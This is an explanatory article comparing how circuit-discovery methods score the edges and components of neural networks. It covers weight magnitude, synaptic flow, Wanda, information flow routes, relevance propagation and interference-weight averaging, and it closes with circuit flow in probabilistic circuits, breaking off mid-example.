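# Edge and Component Importance Measures for Circuit Discovery in Neural Networks

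## What it means to rank the parts of a network

Circuit discovery is the search for the part of a trained neural network that produces a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations to recover the algorithms it has learned. Most methods give every part of the network an importance score, keep the parts with the highest scores, and check whether those parts can produce the behaviour without the rest. The methods differ in how they compute the score, so they can rank the parts of the same network differently. Some use the weights, which stay fixed after training. Others use the activations, which the network computes for each input, or disable a part and measure how much the output changes.

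The selected parts form a circuit, which is a subgraph of the network's full graph of computations. A probabilistic circuit, by contrast, is an entire model that computes a probability through weighted sums and products, with non-negative weights. Probabilistic circuits have their own importance score, circuit flow, which is the probability that sampling passes through a given edge, given that it produced a particular example. The shared word "circuit" is no reason to expect this score to carry over to ordinary networks.

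### Drawing a network as a graph

A computation graph has a node for each unit of computation and an edge wherever the output of one unit enters the input of another. In the simplest case, the nodes are neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a nonlinear function. Each edge then has exactly one weight, so it is natural to treat the edge and the weight as the same thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) similarly defines a circuit as a set of features (directions in a layer's activations, often single neurons) and the weighted edges between them.

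Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, don't fit this picture so well. Researchers usually divide a transformer into attention heads, which move information from one token (a word or piece of a word) to another, and MLP layers, which process each token's information separately. These are the components of the graph. The standard account of how they connect comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. As Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, it treats the network as having one shared channel, the residual stream. Every component takes the current contents of the stream as its input, computes something, and adds its output back in. The stream is therefore always a running sum, and the input to a component v is

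input to v = sum of z_u over all earlier components u,

where z_u is the output of component u. An edge from u to v stands for one term of this sum. That is why a head in the first layer has an edge to a head in the ninth: its output is still in the stream when the later head uses it.

It is also why the edge has no weight of its own. The edge carries a vector as wide as the stream, and the network only adds that vector to the others. The weights are in the output matrix of u, which all the edges leaving u share, and in the input matrices of v, which all the edges entering v share. Multiplying these matrices gives some idea of how strongly the two components could interact. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an MLP neuron as a pair of weight vectors, one determining what the neuron responds to and the other what it adds to the stream. For two neurons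 in different MLP layers, the product is therefore a single number, which the model does not store. For two heads, it is a matrix. The product ignores the normalisation step that rescales the stream before each component uses it, which the paper also leaves out of its equations for simplicity. How much actually passes from one head to another also depends on the text, since a head recomputes which tokens to attend to for every input.

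The number of edges depends on how the researcher defines the nodes. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) counts 15 edges in a two-layer transformer whose nodes are whole attention and MLP layers. The five nodes after the input receive 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 edges, respectively. The count rises to 23 when queries and keys, which an attention head compares to determine where to attend, are separate nodes.

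Much of this research has relied on GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model with 12 layers of 12 heads. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives the usual rule for the model's edges. A head receives an edge from everything in earlier layers, an MLP layer receives those edges plus one from each head in its own layer, and the output receives an edge from every component. Applying this rule, with one node for the input, gives 11,611 edges. If each head receives separate edges for its queries, keys and values (the information it copies), the total is 32,491, close to the 32,000 that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

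A graph can also include a separate copy of each component at every token position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) does this for one set of short prompts and counts about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B. A larger model can still have a smaller graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports about 10,000 edges for Pythia-1b and about 81,000 for the smaller Pythia-410m, because Pythia-1b has fewer layers and heads. Dividing MLP layers into neurons greatly increases the number of components. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. A claim that a circuit contains 1% of the model therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers defined the graph.

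### One sentence and its counterfactual

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes such sentences, and the task has been a standard test case since.

Ranking the parts of a network requires a metric, a number that measures how strongly the behaviour is present. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score that the network gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The logit difference is more useful than a right-or-wrong mark because it also registers small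 shifts.

The next step is ablation, which means replacing the activation of a component or edge and then running the rest of the network. The replacement may be zero, an average, a learned constant, or the value that the same component takes on another input, called the counterfactual input. For the sentence above, a common counterfactual is "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". Neither Mary nor John appears twice in this version, so it gives no reason to prefer one name to the other.

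We run the network on both sentences and store the activations from the Bob sentence. We then run the original sentence again, replacing the output of a single head with its stored value. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.1, the removal effect of that head is a drop of 1.4. Many papers call this the indirect effect.

The counterfactual limits what such an experiment can find. Both sentences contain a shop, a gift and the same grammar, and both call for a person's name at the end. If a head only detects that a name should come next, its output will be much the same on both, and swapping one for the other will change almost nothing. The head may be indispensable for the completion and still score near zero. An importance score is therefore always relative to the counterfactual, and it is also relative to the metric. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) even argue in *MIB*, a benchmark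 for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual largely defines the task, as does the metric.

### From scores to a circuit

Before these methods existed, researchers found circuits largely by hand. Conmy and colleagues describe a workflow in three stages. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric. They then decide how finely to divide the network. Finally, they ablate parts repeatedly, discarding those that prove unnecessary. Most automated methods replace the last stage with a fixed procedure.

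1. Score every edge or component, on each pair of original and counterfactual input if the score depends on the input at all.
2. Average the scores of each edge over the dataset.
3. Rank the edges, usually by absolute value. Some parts of a network work against the right answer, and a full account of the behaviour has to include them. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name.
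4. Select the highest-ranking edges, up to a chosen number or above a threshold. Because each edge has earned its place separately, the selection can contain fragments with no connection to anything else. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, follow a common remedy and prune edges that lead nowhere or come from nowhere.
5. Test the circuit by ablating everything outside it.

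The test uses the sum that defines a component's input. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, write it as

input to v = sum of z_u over edges in the circuit + sum of z′_u over all other edges,

where z′_u is the output of u on the counterfactual. If the circuit contains every edge into v, the component gets the input it would get in the current run anyway. If the circuit contains none of them, it gets its counterfactual input. Faithfulness then measures how much of the behaviour is left:

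faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_ablated) / (m_full − m_ablated),

with m for the metric. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the model with every edge ablated 0.5, and the circuit 3.05, faithfulness is 2.55 / 3 = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues used 0.85 as their target and looked for the smallest number of top-ranking edges that reached it. A value above 1 is possible, and suggests that the selection has left out edges that oppose the right answer. Since any single circuit size is somewhat arbitrary, Mueller and colleagues combine the results for many sizes into two summary figures, CPR and CMD.

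Some methods do not score each edge independently. ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, works backwards from the output and permanently removes an edge if doing so barely changes the output. Whether an edge stays can therefore depend on which edges ACDC has already removed. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. Other methods train a mask over all the edges together.

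### Important to what, where, and on what evidence

An edge can strongly affect the component it enters without affecting the network's final output. Suppose one head supplies nearly everything that a second head responds to, but nothing later in the network uses the second head's output on this task. The edge between them has high local importance because it controls the second head, but no global importance because removing it leaves the final output unchanged. Conversely, counting only direct effects on the output would miss components that act through other components. In GPT-2 small, some heads, which Wang and colleagues call Name Mover Heads, copy "Mary" to the output. Other heads keep the Name Movers from attending to "John" by changing the Name Movers' queries, so their contribution can be seen only by tracing its effects through to the output.

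The term "indirect effect" can be confusing because papers use it in two ways. Wang and colleagues use it only for influence that passes through another head, as opposed to a direct effect on the output. Some papers use it for the removal effect, which is the whole change in the metric after an ablation, by whatever route.

A score can also describe one input or a whole dataset. Early automated work often examined single inputs, as Wu and colleagues recount. Later researchers used averages to explain how a model handles a task in general. But an average hides how the effect varies across inputs. An edge with a removal effect of 4 on a quarter of the inputs and 0 on the rest has the same average as an edge with an effect of 1 on every input.

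Li and Subramani measured how closely importance for a task matches importance for a single input. For each of 1,000 inputs per task, they selected the top 10% of units by a gradient-based estimate of removal effects, then collected the units that appeared in at least half of these selections. This shared set covered a median of 88.6% of a single input's circuit when the units were heads and MLP layers, but only 3.9% when they were individual neurons. A list of the most important neurons for a task may therefore provide very little information about what happened on any one sentence, even if every score is correct.

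Finally, scores differ in the kind of evidence they rest on. Some record an association, such as a unit being highly active when the behaviour occurs or its output resembling the next unit's input. Information flow routes, which Mueller and colleagues class as non-causal, keeps an edge based on that resemblance. Other scores measure or estimate the effect of an intervention.

I think it is easy to underrate the difference between a unit being strongly active and being important. Hanna and colleagues note that certain neurons have activations up to twenty times larger than others in the same layer. A search for the neurons that differ most between, say, sentences and lists of nonsense words is therefore likely to pick them out, regardless of their function. Intervening on a unit does test whether it matters, although the result depends on the replacement value.

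### A three-edge example

A very small network is enough to make these measures disagree. Let an output y receive three edges, from units a, b and c:

y = 5a + 1b + 2c

| | a | b | c | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0 | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| Counterfactual input | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The metric is y. All three edges end at the output, so local and global importance are the same. There is nothing to average because there is only one pair of inputs. The edge from a has the largest weight, the edge from b carries the largest activation, and only c changes between the two inputs. To keep only one edge, we have to decide which of these properties makes an edge most important.

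## Scores read from weights and activations

The simplest way to choose among the three edges is to score each by the magnitude of its weight, |w|, and keep the one with the highest score, which is the edge from a. This takes almost no compute, since the weights are already in memory and sorting them requires no data and no run of the network.

Engineers have long used the same score for pruning, or deleting weights to make a network smaller. They rank the weights within each layer or across the whole network and set the smallest to zero. Turner, Wu and Batson (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic, 2026) recount that this can remove about 90% of the weights in image models without hurting accuracy. But that figure is for networks that are retrained after pruning, which lets the remaining weights compensate for the deleted ones.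 Circuit discovery can't use retraining this way because it aims to explain the network as it is.

Weight magnitude is a local score that measures how much the receiving node's total changes per unit change in the sending node's activation. Even locally, it is incomplete because it omits how much the sender varies, which depends on the data. It also omits whether the receiver matters to the output, which depends on the rest of the network. In the example, the edge from a ranks first with a weight of 5, but a's activation is 0 on both inputs, so the edge contributes nothing to the receiver's total.

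### One function, two rankings

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by 10 therefore multiplies its output by 10. Take a network with two separate paths:

h₁ = ReLU(5x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), y = 0.1h₁ + 2h₂

Now multiply the incoming weight of h₂ by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The unit becomes ten times as active and the next edge shrinks its output by the same factor, so y is unchanged for every possible input. The ranking by magnitude is very different, though:

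| Edge | Weight | Weight after rescaling h₂ | Synaptic flow, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| h₁ → y | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| x₂ → h₂ | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| h₂ → y | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |

Suppose we keep the two edges with the largest weight magnitudes. Before the rescaling, these are x₁ → h₁ and h₂ → y, which don't connect, so the output is always 0. After the rescaling, they are the two edges into the hidden units. The rescaling changes the ranking but not the function, so magnitude can't be ranking edges by what they do for the function.

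Attention weights in transformers can also be rescaled. In any attention head, we can multiply the value weights by 10 and divide the output weights by 10 without changing what the head adds to the residual stream, because the product of the two matrices stays the same. The rescaling is not exact in GPT-2's MLP layers, which use a smoother function than ReLU. The rescaling in attention heads is one reason to rank products of weight matrices, known as virtual weights, rather than the stored parameters.

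Training may not choose among these equivalent networks at random, which gives some support to using magnitude as a score. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) shows that under gradient descent with very small steps, the sum of the squared weights entering a ReLU unit and the sum of the squared weights leaving it change by the same amount, so a unit that starts out balanced stays balanced. However, the result assumes plain gradient descent, and language models usually train with other optimisers, such as Adam. Even perfect balance wouldn't solve the other problem, that a large weight may lead from a unit that is never active or to a unit that nothing depends on.

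### Synaptic flow

Tanaka and colleagues designed a score that takes account of the rest of the network but still needs no data. They call it synaptic flow. For an edge from unit j to unit i, it is

score = (strength of all paths from the inputs to j) × |w| × (strength of all paths from i to the outputs),

where the strength of a path is the product of the absolute weights along it, and the strengths of different paths add up. In the two-path network, both edges of the first path score 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and both edges of the second score 1 × 2 = 2. Keeping the top two now gives a connected path, and the stronger one. Rescaling h₂ makes no difference, since every path through h₂ contains one weight that grew by a factor of 10 and one that shrank by it.

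The scores also obey a conservation rule. The edges entering a hidden unit have the same total score as the edges leaving it, and every set of edges that exactly separates the inputs from the outputs has the same total. In the table, that total is 2.5 for each layer. Tanaka and colleagues prove this more generally, for any score that multiplies a parameter by the derivative of some function of the output with respect to that parameter, assuming activation functions that scale as ReLU does.

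Conservation puts large layers at a disadvantage when edges are ranked across the whole network at once. Every layer has the same total score, so edges in a large layer have lower scores on average, and a single round of pruning can delete the entire layer and cut the network in two while leaving plenty of edges elsewhere. The paper therefore prunes in 100 small rounds and recomputes the scores each time, so that the remaining edges of a shrinking layer gain in score. Magnitude pruning has a similar problem in untrained networks, where the widest layers start with the smallest weights and disappear first.

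Synaptic flow was designed for networks that have not yet been trained. Tanaka and colleagues tested it on 12 combinations of image model and dataset, pruning before training, and it outperformed the alternatives once fewer than about one weight in 30 remained. But training can fit almost any reasonable selection of edges to the task. Gadhikar, Mukherjee and Burkholz (2023), in *Why Random Pruning Is All We Need to Start Sparse*, review evidence that it is hard to outperform random pruning even with elaborate methods of pruning before training, except when very few weights remain. High accuracy after training is therefore weak evidence that a score can find the edges a trained network already relies on.

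Synaptic flow uses absolute values, so it cannot distinguish two paths that always cancel each other from two that reinforce each other. It also uses no data and treats every input as 1. The three-edge network has no further layers to account for, so synaptic flow gives the same scores as magnitude (5, 1 and 2) and again ranks the silent edge first.

### Multiplying by the activation

One way to fix this is to measure what the units do on real inputs, for example by ranking components by their mean activation. But mean activation does not distinguish between the edges leaving a unit, since they all share its activation, or between a unit whose output the network uses and one whose output it discards.

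Multiplying each activation by the weight on the edge is better because it gives the edge's contribution to the receiving unit's total. In the three-edge example, the contributions on the original input are 0, 10 and 2, which add up to the output of 12.

| Score | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Activation | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Activation × weight | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Drop in y when the edge takes its value from the counterfactual | 0 | 0 | 2 |

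Activation times weight correctly ranks a as unimportant. Its ranking is also exactly right for zero ablation, where setting the edge from b to zero would lower y by 10. But the ranking is wrong for explaining the difference between the two inputs. The output falls from 12 to 10 on the counterfactual, and the whole difference comes from c because b supplies 10 in both cases. Keeping only the top edge to explain this difference would therefore keep the edge from b, which does not contribute to it.

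Magnitude fails for a different reason. It describes how strongly y would respond if a became active, which is irrelevant on these two inputs, though it might be the most important fact about the network on another dataset.

#### The Wanda score

To score an edge over a dataset, we need some way of combining many activations. Wanda, short for "pruning by weights and activations", is the best-known choice. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, define it as

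score = |w_ij| × ‖x_j‖,

where w_ij is the weight from input j to output i and ‖x_j‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared activations of j over all the tokens in a small sample of text. In their experiments the sample was 128 sequences. Over the two inputs of the three-edge example, the scores are 0, 14.1 and 2.

Setting w_ij to zero changes the total of unit i by w_ij × x_j on each token, and the sum of the squares of these changes is the square of the Wanda score. For a single weight, Wanda is therefore an exact measure of local importance under zero ablation. It stops being exact when we remove several weights together, because their inputs may be correlated and the changes may partly cancel or compound. SparseGPT, a slower pruning method, accounts for these correlations. Sun and colleagues show that if we ignore them, the SparseGPT score reduces to the square of the Wanda score.

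Sun and colleagues expected magnitude to fail in language models because, once such models reach roughly 6 billion parameters, a few positions in their hidden vectors take values about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight on one of these inputs can contribute far more than a large weight on an ordinary one. *Wanda++* (2025) similarly states that magnitude pruning assumes the inputs to a layer are of similar size.

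The results differ greatly. Sun and colleagues removed half of the weights from LLaMA models without retraining, then measured average accuracy on seven tasks and perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

| | Full model | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, perplexity | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-7B, accuracy | 60.0% | 46.9% | 54.2% |
| LLaMA-65B, perplexity | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 |
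| LLaMA-65B, accuracy | 67.0% | 62.7% | 66.7% |

SparseGPT's scores and its adjustment of the remaining weights together gave a perplexity of 7.22 on the smaller model, so ignoring the correlations raised perplexity very little here.

This gap reflects both the score and the choice of which weights to compare. Magnitude pruning compared all the weights in a layer, whereas Wanda compared only the weights entering the same output unit. When Sun and colleagues ranked weights by magnitude among those leaving the same input unit, perplexity on LLaMA-7B fell from 17.29 to 8.86. Wanda also gave 8.86 with that grouping, since all the weights in a group then share one input norm. I read this as support for their explanation, because grouping by input also avoids comparing weights whose inputs differ in size.

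Later pruning papers treat the result as settled. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes magnitude pruning as performing poorly on large models, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which covers the compression of a Polish language model, still ranks Wanda well above it.

This result is of limited use for circuit discovery. Wanda's grouping removes the same share of inputs from every unit, so the method doesn't identify which units matter, as a circuit should. Pruning also stops much earlier. LLaMA-7B pruned with Wanda already had a perplexity of 84.5 at 70% sparsity, whereas a circuit may contain 1% of the edges or fewer. Finally, Wanda aims to preserve general skill at predicting text, which a specific behaviour such as naming the indirect object may barely affect.

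### Information flow routes

In a transformer, an edge carries a vector, so the contribution of an edge is no longer a single number. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, turn it into one by measuring how closely the vector resembles the sum to which it belongs. If y = z₁ + … + z_m, the score of an edge is

proximity(z_j) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z_j − y‖, 0),

divided by the total proximity of all the edges into y. Here ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A vector equal to the whole sum has the greatest possible proximity, and one that is further from y than y is from zero counts for nothing.

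In the three-edge network, each vector has only one entry. The distances of 0, 10 and 2 from the sum of 12 are 12, 2 and 10, so the proximities are 0, 10 and 2, and the scores are 0, 0.83 and 0.17. The method agrees with activation times weight when all the contributions point the same way, but not when they conflict. Suppose three edges contribute 30, −20 and 2, again totalling 12. The first two are too far from 12 to count, so the third gets a score of 1 although it supplies only a sixth of the total. Real vectors have hundreds of entries or more, so the effect will rarely be this extreme, but the method always puts edges that oppose the final sum at a disadvantage, and circuit researchers often want to keep such edges.

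The search runs backwards from the last token's final representation, keeping every incoming edge whose score exceeds a threshold, which was 0.03 or 0.04 in the GPT-2 small examples. It repeats this at the units those edges came from until it reaches the input. For attention, it splits each head's output by source token, so that an edge links one token's position to another's. The result is always a connected graph. But the scores are local, and the search doesn't multiply them along the path, so an edge that is essential to a barely relevant unit can pass the threshold as easily as one that is essential to the answer. The search also doesn't use a metric. It explains the whole final representation, so the graph for "Mary" is the same whether we want to know why the model ranked it above "John" or above "table".

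The method's main advantage is speed, because it computes all the scores from one run of the network. Ferrando and Voita needed 5 seconds for 50 examples of the indirect-object task, compared with the 8 minutes that Conmy and colleagues reported for ACDC. The method also works on any text, without writing a counterfactual for each input.

The routes for the indirect-object task consisted largely of the heads that Wang and colleagues had found by ablation, along with several others that were active on nearly every input. These others disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the scores for sentences with three different names. As with the b edge, some heads contribute a great deal on any sentence of this form, and only a comparison between inputs can separate them from the heads specific to the task. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used the method alongside a form of ablation to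 compare how models process different languages, also notes that the method tends to find more generic components and larger circuits.

Ferrando and Voita instead argue that ablation has a weakness, because its results depend on the counterfactual. In the task of completing a war's end date with a later year, researchers had used prompts ending in "01" as the counterfactual. The routes hardly changed for these prompts, which makes sense because the model must still choose a number above 01. With "00" instead, the heads that handle the comparison became less important. The example shows that a poor counterfactual can mislead, but it doesn't remove the need for one, because the generic heads dropped out only when Ferrando and Voita used a counterfactual.

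The scores also depend on how finely the researcher divides the network. MLP layers generally score higher than attention heads, which Ferrando and Voita attribute to having split attention into heads while leaving each MLP layer whole. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, gradient-based attribution and learned masks were the better methods for locating circuits.

### Dividing the output among its causes

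Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but it keeps an account of how much each unit is responsible for. The output starts with a relevance equal to its own value. Each unit then passes its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to their contributions:

relevance sent from i to j = (contribution of j to i / total of all contributions to i) × relevance of i

Because the fractions add up to 1, the relevance in every layer adds up to the original output. In the three-edge network, the edges receive 0, 10 and 2. In the two-path network with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is 2.5, of which the first path receives 0.5 and the second 2, the same as their synaptic flow scores. Synaptic flow is in effect relevance propagation on an input of all ones, after replacing every weight by its absolute value. With real data, the scores can differ. If x₁ is 100, relevance propagation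 gives the first path 50 and the second still 2.

Relevance is a global score because it depends on what later units do with a contribution. It also keeps each contribution's sign. Contributions of 30, −20 and 2 receive relevance of 30, −20 and 2, whereas information flow routes give the first two no importance.

Some transformer operations do not divide so neatly, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a set of rules for them. For the given input, they treat three quantities as constants: the factor by which normalisation rescales the stream, the attention pattern of each head, and the part of the MLP's activation function that sets how much of a signal gets through. The remaining computation is linear, except where the network multiplies two signals together. There they apply the half rule, which halves the credit each signal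 receives. Suppose a unit computes u × v with u = 3 and v = 4. Multiplying each signal by its gradient would credit each with 12, for a total of 24, but the output is only 12. Halving gives each signal 6. Arora and colleagues prove that, with these rules, the total score stays the same from layer to layer. They use these scores in place of those from ordinary gradients.

Conservation is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it doesn't make the shares correct. In the product above, setting either signal to zero would remove the entire output of 12, so each signal has a removal effect of 12 but a relevance of only 6. No division of 12 between them could match both removal effects, because the effects add up to 24.

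Scores that treat attention patterns as constant leave out a head's effect on where other heads attend. In GPT-2 small, for example, the heads that steer the Name Mover Heads' attention away from "John" can still receive credit for what they add to the residual stream, but not for the steering. Information flow routes have the same limitation because they also treat attention weights as constant.

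### Weights between features, averaged over data

All these scores assume that the units are worth ranking in the first place. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its edges hard to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a substitute for the MLP layers of Anthropic's models. It consists of up to 30 million features, only a few hundred of which are active on any one token, and many of them have a recognisable meaning. On a single prompt, they score the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t as

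A = a_s × w,

where a_s is the activation of the source and w the virtual weight between the two. This is activation times weight once more, with attention patterns and normalisation held constant.

The scores describe one prompt at a time. Reading the virtual weights without the activations works badly as a way to describe the model in general. A model has far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap, which produces virtual weights between unrelated features. Researchers call these interference weights. Many of them never affect the model's computation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a great many virtual weights join features that were not active together on any of millions of tokens. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied single prompts mainly to avoid such weights.

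Turner and colleagues give an example from a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Its training data includes some titles in capitals, and it can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by following "IN" with "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", as in "solutions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse, and other parts of the model counteract it.

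One solution is to look only at features that are active on a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 addition problems and kept the features that were active on at least 10 of them. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. For example, some linked features for particular final digits to a feature for the final digit of their sum.

The other solution is to average over data. Expected residual attribution, or ERA, is the average contribution of the source over a dataset, counting only the tokens on which the target is active:

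ERA = w × average of (a_s if the target is active, otherwise 0)

A weight of 8 between two features that are never active together has an ERA of 0. A weight of 0.5 has an ERA of 0.2 if, on one token in ten, the target is active and the source has an activation of 4. A second version, TWERA, gives more influence to tokens on which the target is strongly active.

This removes the most obvious interference, but it also hides some real effects. If a source's strong negative weight keeps the target inactive, the two are never active together, so the edge scores 0 despite its effect. Turner and colleagues describe a feature that responds to line breaks in computer code. Its strongest negative weights come from other kinds of white space, and these weights stop the feature from responding strongly there. Its largest positive weights come from the token's position in the text. These look important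 and are always active, but a second route through attention almost exactly cancels their variation, leaving a roughly constant amount.

Averaging local contributions can't reveal whether a weight matters to the final prediction. Turner and colleagues measured that separately, with a score they call effectiveness:

effectiveness = ½ × average over tokens of Var_p(a),

where a lists the amounts that the weight adds to the logits and Var_p is their variance under the model's own output probabilities p. If a weight adds an amount a to the logit of a single token with probability p, the variance is a² × p × (1 − p). Adding 5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001 gives an effectiveness of about 0.001, while adding 1 to that of a token with a probability of 0.3 gives 0.105. A large push towards an implausible word therefore counts for little. The weight from "IN" to "utions" had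 about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the best weights from "IN", and "E" rose to second place.

They then compared the two rankings by deleting weights in order. The small model has about 331 million virtual weights when written out in full. Deleting the least effective 70% raised its loss by only 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07, from a training loss of about 3.3. Ranking by magnitude did far worse at every size, and it was also worse within each type of weight except for negative weights from features to output tokens. This is the clearest recent evidence against judging a weight's importance by its size, although it comes from a very small model, and effectiveness draws on the output as well as on activations. Turner and colleagues report that ERA and TWERA are quite similar to effectiveness.

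Activation alone also does poorly. Ameisen and colleagues turned off individual features and compared the change in the model's output with several scores. Activation and direct edges to the output were each significantly worse predictors on their own than a score that adds up the strengths of all paths from a feature to the output. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between the path-based score and the measured effect was 0.72.

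Large weights are not always misleading. Turner and colleagues also found a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights point to Chinese punctuation and to the first bytes of Chinese characters. Re-sorting these weights by effectiveness changed almost nothing. But one cannot tell from the weights alone whether the largest ones are misleading.

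## Circuit flow in probabilistic circuits

In a probabilistic circuit, each weight is the probability of taking one branch rather than another when the model generates an example, so the weights entering a unit add up to 1. In an ordinary network, by contrast, rescaling can change the weights without affecting the function. Even in a probabilistic circuit, a large weight can be unimportant if hardly any examples use that part of the model. Circuit flow takes into account how much examples use each part. *Sparse Probabilistic Circuits via Pruning and Growing* (Dang, Liu and Van den Broeck, 2022) uses circuit flow to rank edges and proves a bound on how much the model can lose when some of them are deleted.

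### Sums, products and inputs

A probabilistic circuit has three types of unit. An input unit holds a simple distribution over one variable, such as a probability of 0.6 that X₂ is 1. A product unit multiplies the values of the units that feed into it, which treats their variables as independent. A sum unit takes a weighted average of its inputs, which mixes several alternatives. If p_n(x) is the value of unit n on example x, then

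input unit: p_n(x) = f_n(x)

product unit: p_n(x) = product of p_c(x) over all inputs c

sum unit: p_n(x) = sum of θ_c|n × p_c(x) over all inputs c

where f_n is the unit's own distribution and θ_c|n is the weight on the edge from c into n. Only edges into sum units have weights. The value of the last unit, called the root, is the probability of the whole example, or its likelihood.

The graph must also be smooth and decomposable. Smoothness means that all the inputs of a sum unit cover the same variables, and decomposability means that the inputs of a product unit have no variables in common. ICLR Blogposts' *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification* explains that without smoothness, a sum unit could mix a branch that covers X₁ and X₂ with one that covers only X₁, and the mixture would not be a consistent distribution over both variables. A model that meets both conditions can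 compute the exact probability of a partial example, such as an image with missing pixels, in time proportional to the model's size, by setting the input units of the missing variables to 1.

Decomposability also matters for flow because it guarantees that generating one example never uses the same unit twice. A unit used twice would have to be reached through different inputs of some product unit, and those inputs would then share variables, which decomposability forbids.

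### From sampling to flow

To generate an example, we start at the root and work down. At a sum unit, we pick one input at random, with probabilities given by the weights. At a product unit, we follow every input. At an input unit, we draw a value for its variable. Dang and colleagues define the top-down probability q of a unit or edge as the chance that this procedure visits it. The root has a top-down probability of 1, a product unit passes its own on to each of its inputs, and a sum unit divides its own by weight:

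q(n,c) = θ_c|n × q(n)

A unit that feeds several others adds up what it receives from them.

Top-down probability is a global score that needs no data. It equals an edge's weight times the derivative of the root's value with respect to that weight when every input unit outputs 1, which is how synaptic flow would score the edge. Like synaptic flow, it cannot show which edges matter for a particular set of examples.

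Circuit flow is the same probability given that the procedure generated a particular example x. The root again has a flow of 1. The flow of an edge into a sum unit is

F(n,c)(x) = θ_c|n × p_c(x) / p_n(x) × F_n(x),

where F_n(x) is the flow of the unit n. The factor θ_c|n × p_c(x) / p_n(x) comes from Bayes' rule. It is the probability that the sum unit chose input c, given the values that the unit generated. An input with a small weight can therefore have most of the flow if it makes the example much more probable than the alternatives do.

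A product unit passes its full flow to each input. This matches the effect of removing any one factor more closely than the half rule in relevance propagation does, but the total flow is no longer constant from one layer to the next.

Computing the flows takes one forward pass, which stores every p_n(x), and one backward pass from the root. Adding up an edge's flows over a dataset D gives F(n,c)(D), the expected number of examples that use the edge. Dang and colleagues prune the edges with the smallest totals.

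*A Compositional Theory of Curvature in Probabilistic Circuits* (Suresh, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2026) notes that dividing an edge's flow by its weight gives the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to that weight, so flow is weight times gradient. In most networks, this product only estimates the effect of deleting the edge. In a probabilistic circuit, the likelihood is a linear function of any single weight, so the flow is exactly the fraction of the likelihood lost if we set that weight to zero and leave the others unchanged.

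### A worked example

Dang and colleagues illustrate this with a model of four binary variables. At the bottom are two product units:

- Q₁ gives X₂ a probability of 0.6 of being 1, and X₄ a probability of 0.8.
- Q₂ gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2.

Two sum units mix these. S₁ gives Q₁ a weight of 0.8 and Q₂ a weight of 0.2, while S₂ gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Above these are two more product units:

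- P₁ multiplies S₁ by distributions in which X₁ and X₃ are 1 with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2.
- P₂ multiplies S₂ by distributions in which these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3.

The root R mixes P₁ and P₂ with weights of 0.4 and 0.6.

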